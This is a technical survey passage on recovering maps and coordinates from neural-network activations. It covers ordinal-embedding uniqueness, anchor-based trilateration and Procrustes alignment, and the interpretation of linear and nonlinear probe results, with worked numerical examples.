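The argument requires two points in the patch that are not in line with the distant item, so it fails on a railway or a timeline. If stations densely fill the first kilometre of a line and one more stands at kilometre 5, moving the distant station to kilometre 6 changes no comparison between distances. A gap in a set of dates can therefore have almost any length. Even in the plane, finitely many mainland cities produce finitely many dividing lines, so an island city that is far enough out could move directly away from the mainland indefinitely without crossing another one.

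An explicit error bound shows how large a sample might have to be. Le Gouic (2019), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, constructs estimated distances from a complete ranking. For a region whose greatest width is 1, the error in any distance is at most

(48 ÷ log 2) × ε × (1 − log ε).

This bound falls below 1, the width of the whole region, only when ε is below about 0.002. In a flat square, an ε that small requires about 62,500 evenly spaced items, more than Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset contains. The bound covers the worst case in any number of dimensions, so actual errors may be far smaller, but it is too loose to be useful for datasets of the usual size.

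The theorems also assume that every comparison is correct. In *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016) allow random errors, which are more likely when two distances are nearly equal. They find that the number of comparisons needed to predict the others well grows like dn log n. For 39,585 places in two dimensions, that is about 840,000 of the 31 trillion possible comparisons, again leaving out constants. If the researcher knows how the chance of an error depends on the two distances, the error rates also give information about how much those distances differ.

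This result requires independent errors, which is a reasonable assumption when different people judge different triplets, but a network's errors are often systematic. If a network separates one-word place names from two-word names, that separation distorts every comparison between the two groups, and adding more comparisons doesn't average the distortion out.

### Points on a globe

Places on the Earth's surface do not fill a solid region of three-dimensional space, so the theorems above do not directly apply to a globe. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, prove a version for points on a sphere of radius 1. If the items densely fill a patch of an ordinary sphere, and the new layout also lies on such a sphere, comparisons between distances that share an item fix the layout up to rotation and reflection. Scale is fixed too,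 because the radius is given.

Coda and Arias-Castro show that comparisons of distances can fix a layout on a circle only if the points fill more than half of it. Suppose the dates from January to June occupy half of a circular calendar. A network could halve all the angles between them and squeeze the dates into a quarter of the circle. Distance increases with angle in both layouts, so every comparison would keep its result.

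For a language model, the hard assumption to meet is that the activations lie on the same kind of sphere as the places. Rescaling every activation to length 1 puts them on a sphere, but in a 4,096-dimensional space that sphere's surface has 4,095 dimensions, whereas a globe's surface has two.

### The problem of extra dimensions

All the uniqueness theorems for rankings described so far compare layouts with the same number of dimensions. The proof for the plane depends on this when it joins two equilateral triangles along a shared side. In three dimensions, one triangle can rotate about that side. Both triangles remain equilateral, but their outer corners move closer together, and midpoints need not remain midpoints.

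With extra dimensions, a layout of the railway line can preserve the ranking of distances while distorting their proportions. If each kilometre of track is a step of length 1 in a new direction, at right angles to all the earlier steps, then stations m steps apart are √m apart, by Pythagoras's theorem. This staircase needs seven dimensions for eight stations and preserves the ranking, but its longest distance is only 2.65 times its shortest, instead of 7 times. Adding stations reduced the distortion when the gaps alternated along a straight line, but it does not help here. However many stations there are, the distance from one end of the staircase to its middle station is 71% of the distance to the other end, when it should be 50%. In the curved layouts that co-occurrence in text can produce, extra dimensions also allow the proportions to change while the ranking stays the same.

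Le Gouic describes this freedom in general terms. Applying any increasing, subadditive function to every distance gives another valid set of distances with the same ranking. A function is subadditive if its value for a sum of two distances is never more than the sum of its values for each. The square root is one such function. Not all of these sets fit into a space with straight-line distances, but the square root of distance along a line does, as the staircase shows.

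With enough dimensions, a layout can reproduce any ranking of the distances between items. For n items, n − 1 dimensions are enough, because the items can start equally far apart and each distance can then be lengthened or shortened slightly to produce the required order. *Monotone Maps, Sphericity and Bounded Second Eigenvalue* studies the smallest number of dimensions in which this is possible. A model with 8,192-dimensional activations could preserve the ranking of distances among 8,193 cities while keeping all the distances within 1% of one another.

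Le Gouic also proves that uniqueness is restored, in any number of dimensions, if both sets of distances are geodesic, meaning that any two points have a third point halfway between them. The staircase fails this condition. Station 2 is 1 unit from both station 1 and station 3, but a point halfway between stations 1 and 3 would be only 0.71 units from each. Researchers could test a network for the same failure by checking whether the activation for a place midway between two others is half as far from each of their activations as those two are from each other.

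Path lengths along a smooth curve or surface always satisfy the halfway condition. So if the items were dense enough, a network that preserved the complete ranking of path lengths would also preserve the path lengths themselves, up to one scale factor. This makes the ranking of path lengths a much stronger test than the ranking of straight-line distances between activations.

A researcher can recover a flat map of towns from activations that curve through thousands of dimensions, as long as the activation distances preserve the ranking of distances between the towns. The researcher keeps only the ranking and looks for a two-dimensional layout that fits it. The uniqueness theorems then apply, so with enough towns the layout must be close to the true map. The researcher has to assume from the start that the world is two-dimensional.

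*Revealing the Basis* (Anderton, Pavlu and Aslam, 2018) presents a method for estimating dimension from comparisons alone. With 1,000 points, it correctly gave 2 for points filling a disc, but only about 4.5 for points filling a ten-dimensional ball. The staircase and the straight railway line produce the same comparisons, so the method would give the same answer for both. It estimates how many dimensions the ranking requires, which can be far fewer than the activations occupy.

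Finding the layout can also be difficult in practice. Anderton and colleagues report that standard optimisation methods often get stuck on poor solutions, even when every comparison is correct and the program is given the right dimension. The ranking of distances in those solutions tends to be almost random, so a failed reconstruction doesn't show that the activations lack the ranking being sought.

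## Recovering coordinates by anchoring a few known points

A network's activations could preserve every distance between cities without revealing any city's latitude. The distances are in the network's own units, and they do not determine the map's position, its orientation or whether it is mirrored. A researcher can supply the missing information with anchors, which are items whose true coordinates are given.

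In *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015) applied classical scaling to the train travel times between five Swiss cities, taken from a railway timetable, then rotated and resized the result to match a real map. The fit was remarkably good, even though trains run at different speeds and the tracks bend around lakes and mountains. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* (2026) also describes rotating and resizing a layout, this one built from the air distances between 20 Brazilian state capitals.

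### How many anchors a layout needs

On a flat map, one anchor fixes the position, but the map can still rotate around it and change size. A second anchor fixes the rotation and scale. The only remaining ambiguity is whether the map is flipped over the line through the two anchors, since flipping it moves neither of them. A third anchor off that line resolves this.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested how closely language models' representations of city and country names match real geography. Their example is whether a model can locate Rome given the positions of Paris and Berlin. The models generally encoded limited geographic information, with larger models doing best. In this example, even exact distances from Paris and Berlin would not be enough to locate Rome, because the point in the sea off north-east Scotland that mirrors Rome across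 the Paris–Berlin line is exactly as far from each city as Rome is. Adding Madrid as an anchor would distinguish the two points, since it is about 1,400 kilometres from Rome and about 2,000 from the mirror point.

Arias-Castro points out that two affine transformations of d-dimensional space are identical if they agree on d + 1 points in general position (in the plane, three points not on one line). Similarity transformations are affine, so d + 1 such anchors are always enough to determine one.

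| Layout | Numbers to fit | Also to settle | Anchors that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | 2 | Direction | 2 |
| Flat map | 4 | Handedness | 3 not on one line |
| Globe of known centre and radius | 3 | Handedness | 3 not on one great circle |
| Solid space | 7 | Handedness | 4 not in one plane |

Symmetrical layouts make it harder to tell which activation belongs to which point. Suppose a researcher knows the exact distances between the activations for the 64 squares of a chessboard, but not which activation belongs to which square. The distances reveal a square grid, which looks the same in four orientations and in the mirror image of each, so eight ways of assigning activations to squares fit equally well. Identifying the activation for b1 leaves only one, but identifying the activation for a1 instead would leave two, because flipping the board over the diagonal from a1 to h8 keeps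 a1 in place. The distances between European capitals have no such symmetry, so a researcher with a true map could use them to match each activation to its capital.

### Locating items one at a time

Trilateration finds an item's position from its distances to the anchors. Suppose anchors A, B and C are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), measured in kilometres, and a town's squared distances from them are 5, 13 and 2. The town's coordinates then satisfy three equations:

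x² + y² = 5

(x − 4)² + y² = 13

x² + (y − 3)² = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the squares and leaves 8x − 16 = −8, so x = 1. Subtracting the third from the first leaves 6y − 9 = 3, so y = 2. The town is at (1, 2), which satisfies the first equation because 1² + 2² = 5.

More anchors give more equations than unknowns, so the researcher looks for the position that fits them best. *Perturbation Bounds for Procrustes, Classical Scaling, and Trilateration* (Arias-Castro, Javanmard and Pelletier, 2018) analyses one such method, by de Silva and Tenenbaum, which recovers every position exactly if the distances contain no errors.

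Trilateration locates each item from its distances to the anchors, so it does not need the distances between items. *A Dual Basis Approach for Structured Robust Euclidean Distance Geometry* (2025) also relies on this advantage. With ten anchors, locating the 39,585 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset requires about 396,000 distances instead of 783 million. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) located US cities, including Dallas and Indianapolis, from distances a language model predicted, but this tests the model's answers, not its activations.

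The subtraction also removes any amount added equally to all of an item's squared distances. In the earlier invented network, a third number separates ports from inland towns, so a port's squared distance from every inland anchor is too large by 1,000,000. The excess cancels, and the method still places a port at (1, 2) correctly. But if B is a port and everything else is inland, only the squared distance to B has the excess, and x comes out as −124,999 instead of 1.

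### Converting activation distances into kilometres

If a network preserves the metric, any pair of anchors gives the conversion factor, but if it preserves only the ranking, no single factor converts every distance. Suppose, for example, that every activation distance is the square root of the world distance. The town's squared activation distances from the anchors are then 2.24, 3.61 and 1.41, and the same subtraction puts it at about (1.83, 1.64), roughly 900 metres from its true position.

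A researcher can use the anchors to detect this problem and help correct it. They are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart in the world, but 1.73, 2 and 2.24 apart in the activations. A researcher who recognises the square-root relationship can square each activation distance to recover the world distance, and trilateration then gives the right answer. Even a straight line fitted to the three pairs of distances removes most of the error.

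| Conversion to kilometres | Squared distances used | Position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24, 3.61, 1.41 | (1.83, 1.64) |
| Straight line fitted to anchor pairs | 4.17, 13.26, 0.69 | (0.86, 2.08) |
| Square-root curve fitted to anchor pairs | 5, 13, 2 | (1, 2) |

Ten anchors form 45 pairs, which may be enough to draw the curve without assuming a formula. But the curve is reliable only over the range of distances those pairs cover. In this example, two of the town's three distances are shorter than the shortest distance between anchors, so the researcher has to extend the curve beyond the data.

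When the curve levels off, as it does in layout B, estimates of long distances can have large errors. In layout B, an error of 0.01 in the activation distance changes the estimated world distance by about 30 metres when the true distance is 1 kilometre, but by more than half a kilometre when the true distance is 6 kilometres. Nearby anchors are therefore much more useful than distant ones.

### Building the layout first

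Alternatively, the researcher can build the whole layout from the relations before using any known coordinates, then fit one similarity transformation to the anchors and apply it to every item. This second step is called Procrustes alignment.

Suppose classical scaling of the activation distances puts A at (1, 1), B at (1, 3), C at (2.5, 1) and the town at (2, 1.5). For a position (u, v) in this layout, every similarity transformation gives world coordinates of the form

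x = au − bv + s, y = bu + av + t

or, if the layout is a mirror image,

x = au + bv + s, y = bu − av + t.

The numbers a and b together set the rotation and scale, and s and t set the shift. The researcher fits both versions to the anchors by least squares and keeps the one that fits better. Here the mirror-image version fits exactly with a = 0, b = 2 and s = t = −2, which puts the town at (1, 2). The best fit of the other version misses the anchors by about 2 kilometres.

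Dokmanić and colleagues' method works for layouts with any number of dimensions. It subtracts the anchors' average position from both sets of coordinates, then uses a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, to find the best rotation or reflection. The formula in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) also includes a scale factor. Geographers have long used a related method, bidimensional regression, and the software described in *BiDimRegression* makes it available to other fields.

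Three anchors on a two-dimensional map supply six coordinates. A similarity transformation has four adjustable numbers, so two coordinates remain to test the fit. An affine transformation has six and fits any three anchors perfectly (unless the layout puts them on one line), which leaves nothing to test. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) allows an intermediate amount of freedom by giving each dimension its own scale in the alignment, which could hide a layout stretched to twice its proper width.

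*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes how researchers align word embeddings in different languages, using a seed dictionary of known translations as anchors. A more flexible alignment can improve one score while worsening another. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared Procrustes alignment with more flexible affine maps on 36 language pairs. The affine maps had a lower squared error for every pair, but Procrustes alignment retrieved the correct match more often, by 11 percentage points on average.

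If only the ranking of activation distances is reliable, the researcher can use nonmetric scaling to build a layout from the ranking, then align it with the anchors. The uniqueness theorems cover such a layout, and the researcher doesn't need every comparison. Arias-Castro shows that if the comparisons involve well-chosen landmarks, the number needed per item can grow arbitrarily slowly as items are added.

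Scaling always produces a layout, even when the data have no structure. *Learning Effects in Concept Association* includes a "map" drawn from a matrix of random numbers. Such a map can fit three anchors well. If the anchors' positions in the world and in the layout are independent random draws from a normal distribution, the better of the two versions explains 62.5% of the variance in the anchors' coordinates on average. With 20 anchors, each version explains only about 5%.

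For this reason, the score should come from items that were not anchors. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) aligned a layout of human values built from text embeddings with one built from people's ratings, and reported congruence scores of 0.88 and 0.82 for the two dimensions. Those scores use the same points as the alignment, so they measure how well the two layouts agree, not how well a few known positions predict the rest.

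### Noise, badly placed anchors and distant items

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove a bound on the typical position error in trilateration. When the items far outnumber the anchors, it is roughly

C × (e/w + rsε/w²),

where e is the typical error in the squared distances, ε is the largest error in an anchor's position and C is an unspecified constant. The other letters measure spread: w is the anchors' spread in their narrowest direction, r is their spread in their widest direction and s is the spread of the items to be located.

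The bound grows quickly when the anchors are nearly in line, because w is then small. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 in the squared distance from C moves the town by 17 metres. If C were at (0, 0.3) instead of (0, 3), the same error would move it by 170 metres. Classical scaling has a similar problem with long, narrow layouts. Its bound is proportional to 1/w², where w now measures the layout's narrowest spread.

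Errors also grow with distance from the anchors. A 1% error in the distance from C moves the town at (1, 2) by about 7 metres, but moves a town 100 kilometres away by about 33 kilometres. Procrustes alignment has the same weakness. If two anchors are 100 kilometres apart and one is 5 kilometres out of place at right angles to the line between them, aligning the map on those two anchors rotates all of it by about 3 degrees, which moves a town 1,000 kilometres away by 50 kilometres.

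Anchors should surround the items and spread in every direction. One method starts with a random item and repeatedly adds the item farthest from the anchors chosen so far. De Silva and Tenenbaum found that random selection was usually good enough. For items spread evenly over a square, a bound by Arias-Castro and colleagues gives 259 random anchors at least a 95% chance of having at least half the items' spread in the narrowest direction. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

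*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* offers some evidence that a few known examples can be enough to recover coordinates from a real model. It used two pairs of seed examples to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from a commercial model's text embeddings. The estimates were imprecise, and the scaling step itself determined the most extreme ones. The latitude estimates for Cape Horn and the Svalbard seed bank, which are both at extremes of latitude, are therefore weak evidence. Their longitude estimates are more informative, and both were nearly right.

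### Why anchoring differs from probing

Aligning an existing flat layout with the true map requires only four numbers and a choice of whether to mirror it. A linear probe that predicts latitude and longitude from activations of 8,192 numbers has 16,386 fitted parameters. Without a penalty on its weights, such a probe can match any coordinates, even shuffled ones, for up to 8,193 places whose activations are in general position. Three anchors contain almost no information about the other 39,582 places in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, so if they are enough to locate those places accurately, the layout must already be present in the relations between activations.

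The contrast is smaller when a probe is also trained on only a few places. In ridge regression, each set of weights is a combination of the training activations, so a probe trained on 20 anchors has only 20 adjustable numbers per coordinate. Its prediction for any other place depends on that place's inner products with the anchors, which are also relations between activations. But the probe still has 40 adjustable numbers across the two coordinates, enough to fit the 20 anchors' positions almost exactly if the penalty is small.

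Many methods lie between these two. A researcher could keep the 20 strongest dimensions of a layout and fit a linear map from them to latitude and longitude, which requires fitting 42 numbers. This might be necessary if the two strongest dimensions reflect something other than location, such as whether a town is a port. The more dimensions the researcher keeps, the more the result depends on the known coordinates.

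Anchoring can fail where a probe succeeds because, unlike a probe, it cannot ignore irrelevant features. Choices made before the alignment can also give the method more freedom than its four numbers provide. For example, a researcher might try 30 layers and three measures of distance, then report the best of the 90 results.

### A test on held-out regions

A demanding test would locate a whole region using only anchors from elsewhere. The researcher could fix the layer, the distance measure and the number of dimensions in advance, then choose anchors from every continent except South America. The researcher could use activations for South American cities to build the layout, but could not use those cities' geographic coordinates to align it or convert the distances.

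The score should be R² within South America, because a network that represented only each city's continent could score well on a worldwide R² but would score about zero at best within one continent. A permutation baseline, which shuffles the activations among the South American cities, would show how much of the score depends on their individual positions. A probe trained on the same anchors would show whether the extra weights help or hurt outside the regions where they were fitted. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test with withheld countries, but trained their probe on all the remaining places.

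If the test fails in South America, the network may have misplaced the continent, or a small error of rotation or scale in the alignment may have grown with distance from the anchors. Repeating the test on a region surrounded by anchors, such as central Europe, would help distinguish these causes. A second alignment using only anchors inside South America would show whether the continent's internal layout is correct even if its position is not.

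### Anchors without coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) use "anchor" in a different sense in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. Their anchors are chosen inputs, such as particular words or images, without world coordinates. The researchers describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each anchor, so with 300 anchors, an input's relative representation is a list of 300 numbers.

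Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points can arrange their activations in nearly the same way but with different orientations, so parts of one network do not work with the other. The method addresses this by using cosine similarities, which do not change when the activations are rotated, reflected or rescaled. Shifting the activations does change the similarities, so Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation steps common in neural networks to prevent shifts.

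They compared two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words with 300 random anchors. With the original coordinates, none of a word's ten nearest neighbours in one set were among the ten around the same word's position in the other. With relative representations, about half of them matched. They also joined the first half of one image-reconstruction network to the second half of another without further training. The average error was 8.2 with relative representations and 100.6 with the original activations, compared with 2.8 for intact networks using relative representations.

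Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) address two weaknesses of this approach in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*. Random anchors can be redundant, so theirs are weighted averages of many inputs, with weights learned in training. Because cosine similarity ignores an activation's length, they replace it with an inner product calculated after whitening, which centres the activations and rescales them to have equal spread in every direction.

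The researchers tested the method on four small language models by checking whether a sentence's description in one model was closest to the same sentence's description in another. Random anchors with cosine similarity succeeded at most 10% of the time for any pair of models, and usually less than 2%. The new method succeeded between 82% and 96% of the time. Whitening alone does not explain the gain, because with random anchors, whitening was often less accurate than cosine similarity in a separate image-classification test.

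These results are good evidence that separately trained networks share many relations between inputs, but they do not show that those relations match the world. Two networks could share exactly the same relations while both place ports near other ports and far from inland towns, regardless of the true distances. To test a network against geography, a researcher would have to compare each place's similarities to the anchors with its true distances from them, or give the anchors coordinates and locate the other places by trilateration.

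The newer method is also less sensitive to distance. The exact whitened inner product stays the same under any invertible affine transformation, so it cannot distinguish an accurate map from one stretched to ten times its proper width. This is only approximately true of the version used in the experiments, which adjusts the whitening slightly for numerical stability. Two networks can therefore match on this measure even if the distances within them are very different, and a linear probe can likewise succeed on both.

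## What it shows when a coordinate probe fails

If no linear probe can recover the target coordinates from a network's activations, the straight-line distances between activations don't match the distances between those coordinates. If they did match, some linear formula would recover the coordinates. The activations may still preserve rankings, neighbourhoods or path lengths, or they may match a different set of coordinates. A successful probe doesn't show that distances are preserved, because a linear probe can also succeed on a badly stretched layout.

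### Why preserved distances guarantee success

Take a town O, a second town E exactly 1 kilometre east of it, and any other town T. Call their activations o, e and t. The inner product of the step from O to T and the step from O to E depends only on the three distances between the towns:

(t − o)·(e − o) = ½(|t − o|² + |e − o|² − |t − e|²).

The same identity holds for positions on the ground. If every activation distance is c times the matching world distance, every squared distance is c² times as large, and so is the inner product. On the ground, the inner product of a displacement with a 1-kilometre step east is just the number of kilometres east. Therefore

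kilometres east of O = (t − o)·(e − o) ÷ c².

This is a linear probe whose weights are the numbers in e − o, each divided by c². A town 1 kilometre north of O gives the weights for the other coordinate in the same way. If there are no towns in those spots, any two towns that don't lie on a single line with O will do, because the steps to them can be combined into a step east. In layout A of the railway line, c is 0.5 and the step between adjacent stations is (0.3, 0.4), so the weights are 1.2 and 1.6. These are the weights that recovered the kilometre marks earlier. The formula works for every T, so a probe fitted on a few towns also works on the rest, unless a heavy penalty shrinks its weights.

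A similar guarantee holds when the distances are slightly wrong. Suppose towns are spread evenly over a square 1,000 kilometres wide, and every activation distance is within 1% of the right value. If O and E are at two corners of the square, the same formula gives each town's east–west position with an error of at most about 40 kilometres, so R² is at least 0.98. An R² of 0.8 from a well-trained probe on such a region would therefore rule out the activations preserving distances even to within 1%.

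A failed coordinate probe would not rule out a perfect ranking of distances. Suppose the activations of the eight stations preserve the ranking of all 28 distances, but the distances between activations are all within 0.1% of one another. A ridge probe trained on seven stations then places the eighth close to the average position of the seven, regardless of where it really is. Repeating this for each station gives an R² of about −0.3. With thousands of items, a probe can combine many tiny differences and may succeed.

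A failed linear probe would not rule out preserved path lengths either. In layout C, where the line bends round most of a circle, distances along the curve are exactly proportional to kilometres, but the best linear formula for the kilometre mark has an R² of only 0.73. A nonlinear probe that works out the angle around the circle could recover every station's position.

### Longitude on a perfect globe

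The choice of coordinates can make a probe fail on a perfect map. Suppose a network's activations place every city exactly where it lies on a globe of radius 1, in some rotated position. By the argument above, a linear probe recovers the three straight-line coordinates perfectly:

x = cos(latitude) × cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) × sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude).

Latitude isn't a linear function of these, but it comes close. For places spread evenly over the globe, the best linear probe for latitude has an R² of 0.99. Longitude, measured from −180 to 180 degrees, does much worse. By symmetry, only y helps to predict it. In radians, the average of longitude times y is π/4, the average of y² is 1/3 and the variance of longitude is π²/3, so

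R² = (π/4)² ÷ (1/3 × π²/3) = 9/16, or about 0.56.

The score also depends on which places are in the dataset. It rises to 0.99 for places spread along the equator from 90 degrees west to 90 degrees east, because longitude doesn't wrap round within that range and the curve is nearly straight over much of it. A longitude score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far round the globe the places extend.

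A better method is to train the probe to predict x, y and z, then calculate longitude as the angle whose cosine and sine are proportional to x and y. Beckmann and colleagues did something similar with the direction from a taxi to its destination, which their Manhattan network represents on a circle. They found one axis for the cosine of the direction and another for the sine, then calculated the angle from both. The median error was 18.1 degrees, compared with 90 for random guessing.

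### When a probe succeeds but distances don't match

A probe's success is much weaker evidence than its failure, because a probe can rely on directions in which the activations hardly vary. In the invented network that separates ports from inland towns, a linear probe works perfectly even though one irrelevant number dominates the distances between activations.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) proposes supplementing the usual probe score, forward R², with reverse R², which measures how much of the variation in the activations the coordinates explain. Forward R² is high whether a grid is laid out as a flat plane or lifted onto a curved surface, but reverse R² distinguishes the two. In an experiment with a two-dimensional grid, a trained network's activations formed a plane and a random network's formed a curved surface.

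The two scores are easy to calculate for some earlier examples. In the staircase example, each kilometre of track is a step in a new direction. In the port example, towns are spread evenly over a square 300 kilometres wide, and a random half of them are ports.

| Layout | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 1 | 1 |
| Staircase of eight stations | 1 | 0.62 |
| Ports and inland towns | 1 | 0.06 |
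| Layout C | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Flat map stretched tenfold from east to west | 1 | 1 |

Two perfect scores, as in the last row, show only that the activations are an affine copy of the coordinates. That copy may still be stretched or sheared, so a researcher also has to check the distances.

The Manhattan network, whose coordinate probe was almost perfect, is a real case of the same gap. Beckmann and colleagues report a participation ratio of 101 for its intersection features at layer 18, which means that the variation is spread over roughly a hundred directions. From that figure it follows that no two directions can contain more than about 14% of the variation. Latitude and longitude can therefore explain at most 14% of it, whereas in a flat map that preserved distances they would explain all of it. (The probe's score comes from layer 6, so the comparison is only approximate.)

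*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures of similarity between networks are equivalent to averaging the agreement of linear probes over many possible targets. A coordinate probe tests only one or two of those targets, which helps explain more generally why probes and distance-based scores can disagree.

### Failures caused by the test

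A low score can result from how the researcher ran the test. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) re-examines a network that learns to represent a simple world of two rooms. Training logs suggested that one version represented the agent's position worse than another, with R² of 0.93 to 0.95 compared with 0.99 to 1. After the researchers repaired a normalisation problem in both versions and tested them on identical images, the scores were 0.9971 and 0.9977. Both scored 0.9994 with a nonlinear probe, so the gap in the logs did not reflect a difference in geometry.

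The choice of layer can have a larger effect. An, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, gave language models spatial puzzles in English, Chinese and Arabic. The best linear probe for an object's position after a series of moves had an R² of 0.457. Scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply towards the final layer, so a researcher who probed only that layer could have concluded that the model never represented the position.

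For puzzles about orientation, R² was about zero at every layer. The Qwen models that An and colleagues tested also answered only 23% to 28% of these questions correctly, which is close to chance, so the information may simply be missing. But a probe's score doesn't always follow a model's performance. On the English puzzles about moves, Llama-3-8B answered 2% correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 62%, yet their probe scores were 0.394 and 0.402. (Two per cent is so far below chance that Llama may have had trouble with the answer format.)

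A probe can also fail because it is applied at the wrong point in the computation. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, trained a small language model on statements about 1,024 invented places in a city 100 kilometres square. Each statement gave the distance and direction between two places, but never their coordinates. When the model was trained to predict all the text, a nonlinear probe recovered the places' coordinates almost perfectly. When it was trained to predict only the answers to questions, the probe's R² fell to 0.46 and 0.53 for the two coordinates. But this second model stated the distances between pairs it hadn't seen more accurately, with an average error of 0.003% against 0.11%.

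Xia and colleagues explain that the second method does not directly train the representations of the names, and conclude that a well-organised layout of individual places isn't strictly necessary for answering such questions. They probed activations from the last layer after the model had processed a single name. The model processes two names when it answers a question, and it may assemble the geography only then. The low scores therefore show that the layout is absent from the activations they probed, but not that the network has no layout.

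### Curved encodings and missing information

If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the information is probably present in a curved or otherwise nonlinear form. Xia and colleagues found a clear case when they extended the training to include routes through the city and probed the model for its position at each step. Place names are included for comparison.

| What the probe predicts | Linear R² (x, y) | Nonlinear R² (x, y) | Linear mean error | Nonlinear mean error |
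|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a named place | 0.97, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.0 km | 1.2 km |
| Current position on a route | 0.68, 0.69 | 0.99, 0.99 | 18.7 km | 3.0 km |

The argument about preserved distances implies that straight-line distances between the activations on a route can't closely match distances in the city. The network may still preserve path lengths or neighbourhoods. A flexible probe might itself compute the position from traces of the route's wording, but the same kind of probe scored only 0.05 and 0.17 on the model before it was trained on the city. The trained network must therefore do most of the computation of the position.

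In another of their experiments, a linear probe predicted the distance between two places from their concatenated activations. Its R² was 0.20, compared with 1.00 for a nonlinear probe. This failure is almost no evidence about the map, because distance is not a linear function of the places' four coordinates. If the places were spread evenly over a square, even a linear probe given their exact positions would have an R² of zero.

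The same problem affects one of the best-known contrasts between linear and nonlinear probes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids presented as text. Given an activation and a cell's coordinates, their probes classified the cell as agent, goal, wall or open space. On 11 by 11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear one 39.1%. They conclude that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly.

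That may be true, but this linear probe could do badly even if the activation contained the agent's exact coordinates. It adds one contribution from the activation to another from the cell's coordinates, so it has no direct way to compute whether the two positions match. A linear probe that predicted the agent's x and y would be a fairer test of the geometry.

Their results also show that the encoding is coarse. The nonlinear probe often labelled several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, and it detected walls poorly. Its best guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps away, even on 15 by 15 grids. Small errors like this lower the probe's accuracy at naming the exact cell much more than they lower its R². On a grid of that size, a probe that was always one cell off in each direction would never name the right cell, but its R² would be about 0.95.

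When a nonlinear probe fails as well, the information may be gone. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and tests whether its summary of a caption retains spatial relations, such as one object being left of another. At the last layer, a linear probe scored 0.066 on spatial relations and a nonlinear one scored 0.086. A probe given only a list of the caption's words scored 0.359. On those word lists, the nonlinear probe did worse than the linear one, so a more flexible probe doesn't always recover more, and the failure of both probes doesn't quite prove that the information is absent. The evidence for a loss is still good here, because the relation was easy to recover from the words that went into the model.

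### Mirrored and collapsed positions

If a network gives two places the same activation, no probe can tell them apart. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this in small GPT-2 models trained on 4-by-4 grids. The squares had new random names in every example, so a model had to infer the layout from the moves it was shown.

One model learned to predict random walks on a grid of squares. A linear probe for the squares' coordinates improved from an R² of 0.15 at the first layer to 0.93 at the eighth, and the directions for x and y were almost at right angles. In the last layers, the squares regrouped by which moves they allowed, and the four central squares formed a single cluster.

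Two other models learned to find shortest paths. The first was trained only on routes that visited every square once, and its activations were nearly identical for squares that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid. The second was trained further on random walks. Its activations kept a noisy grid pattern through the middle layers, then collapsed into columns at the last layer.

If mirrored squares had exactly the same activation, even the best probe would place both on the line midway between them. R² would be 0 for the mirrored coordinate but could still be 1 for the other, so the average could be 0.5 even though the mirrored coordinate was completely lost. Baumgartner and colleagues don't report probe scores for the path-finding models. They saw the mirroring and the columns in plots of the strongest principal components, and a probe might still find small differences in directions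 that the plots leave out. The plots are therefore good evidence that the overall distances don't match the grid, but weaker evidence that the positions can't be recovered.

### How the form of the input can break up a map

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced a network's poor map to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had trained the network in 2025 to predict the orbits of planets. Each coordinate ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and was divided into 7,000 bins. The network treated every bin as a separate word, with its own random list of numbers at the start of training, so it had no initial information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001.

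After the network had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe recovered the bins' positions with an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 units, that corresponds to a typical error of about 11 units, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. When Liu and colleagues plotted a circular orbit using the probe's predictions, the points formed four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. The network had learned roughly where the bins were but not which ones were close neighbours.

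In smaller experiments with simple waves, they measured how the unexplained share of the variance depends on the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 ÷ D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same score. Using more numbers to represent each bin stopped helping beyond about eight numbers. Using fewer bins gave a much better map. Feeding in the coordinates as continuous numbers removed the problem, because the input then already contained the map.

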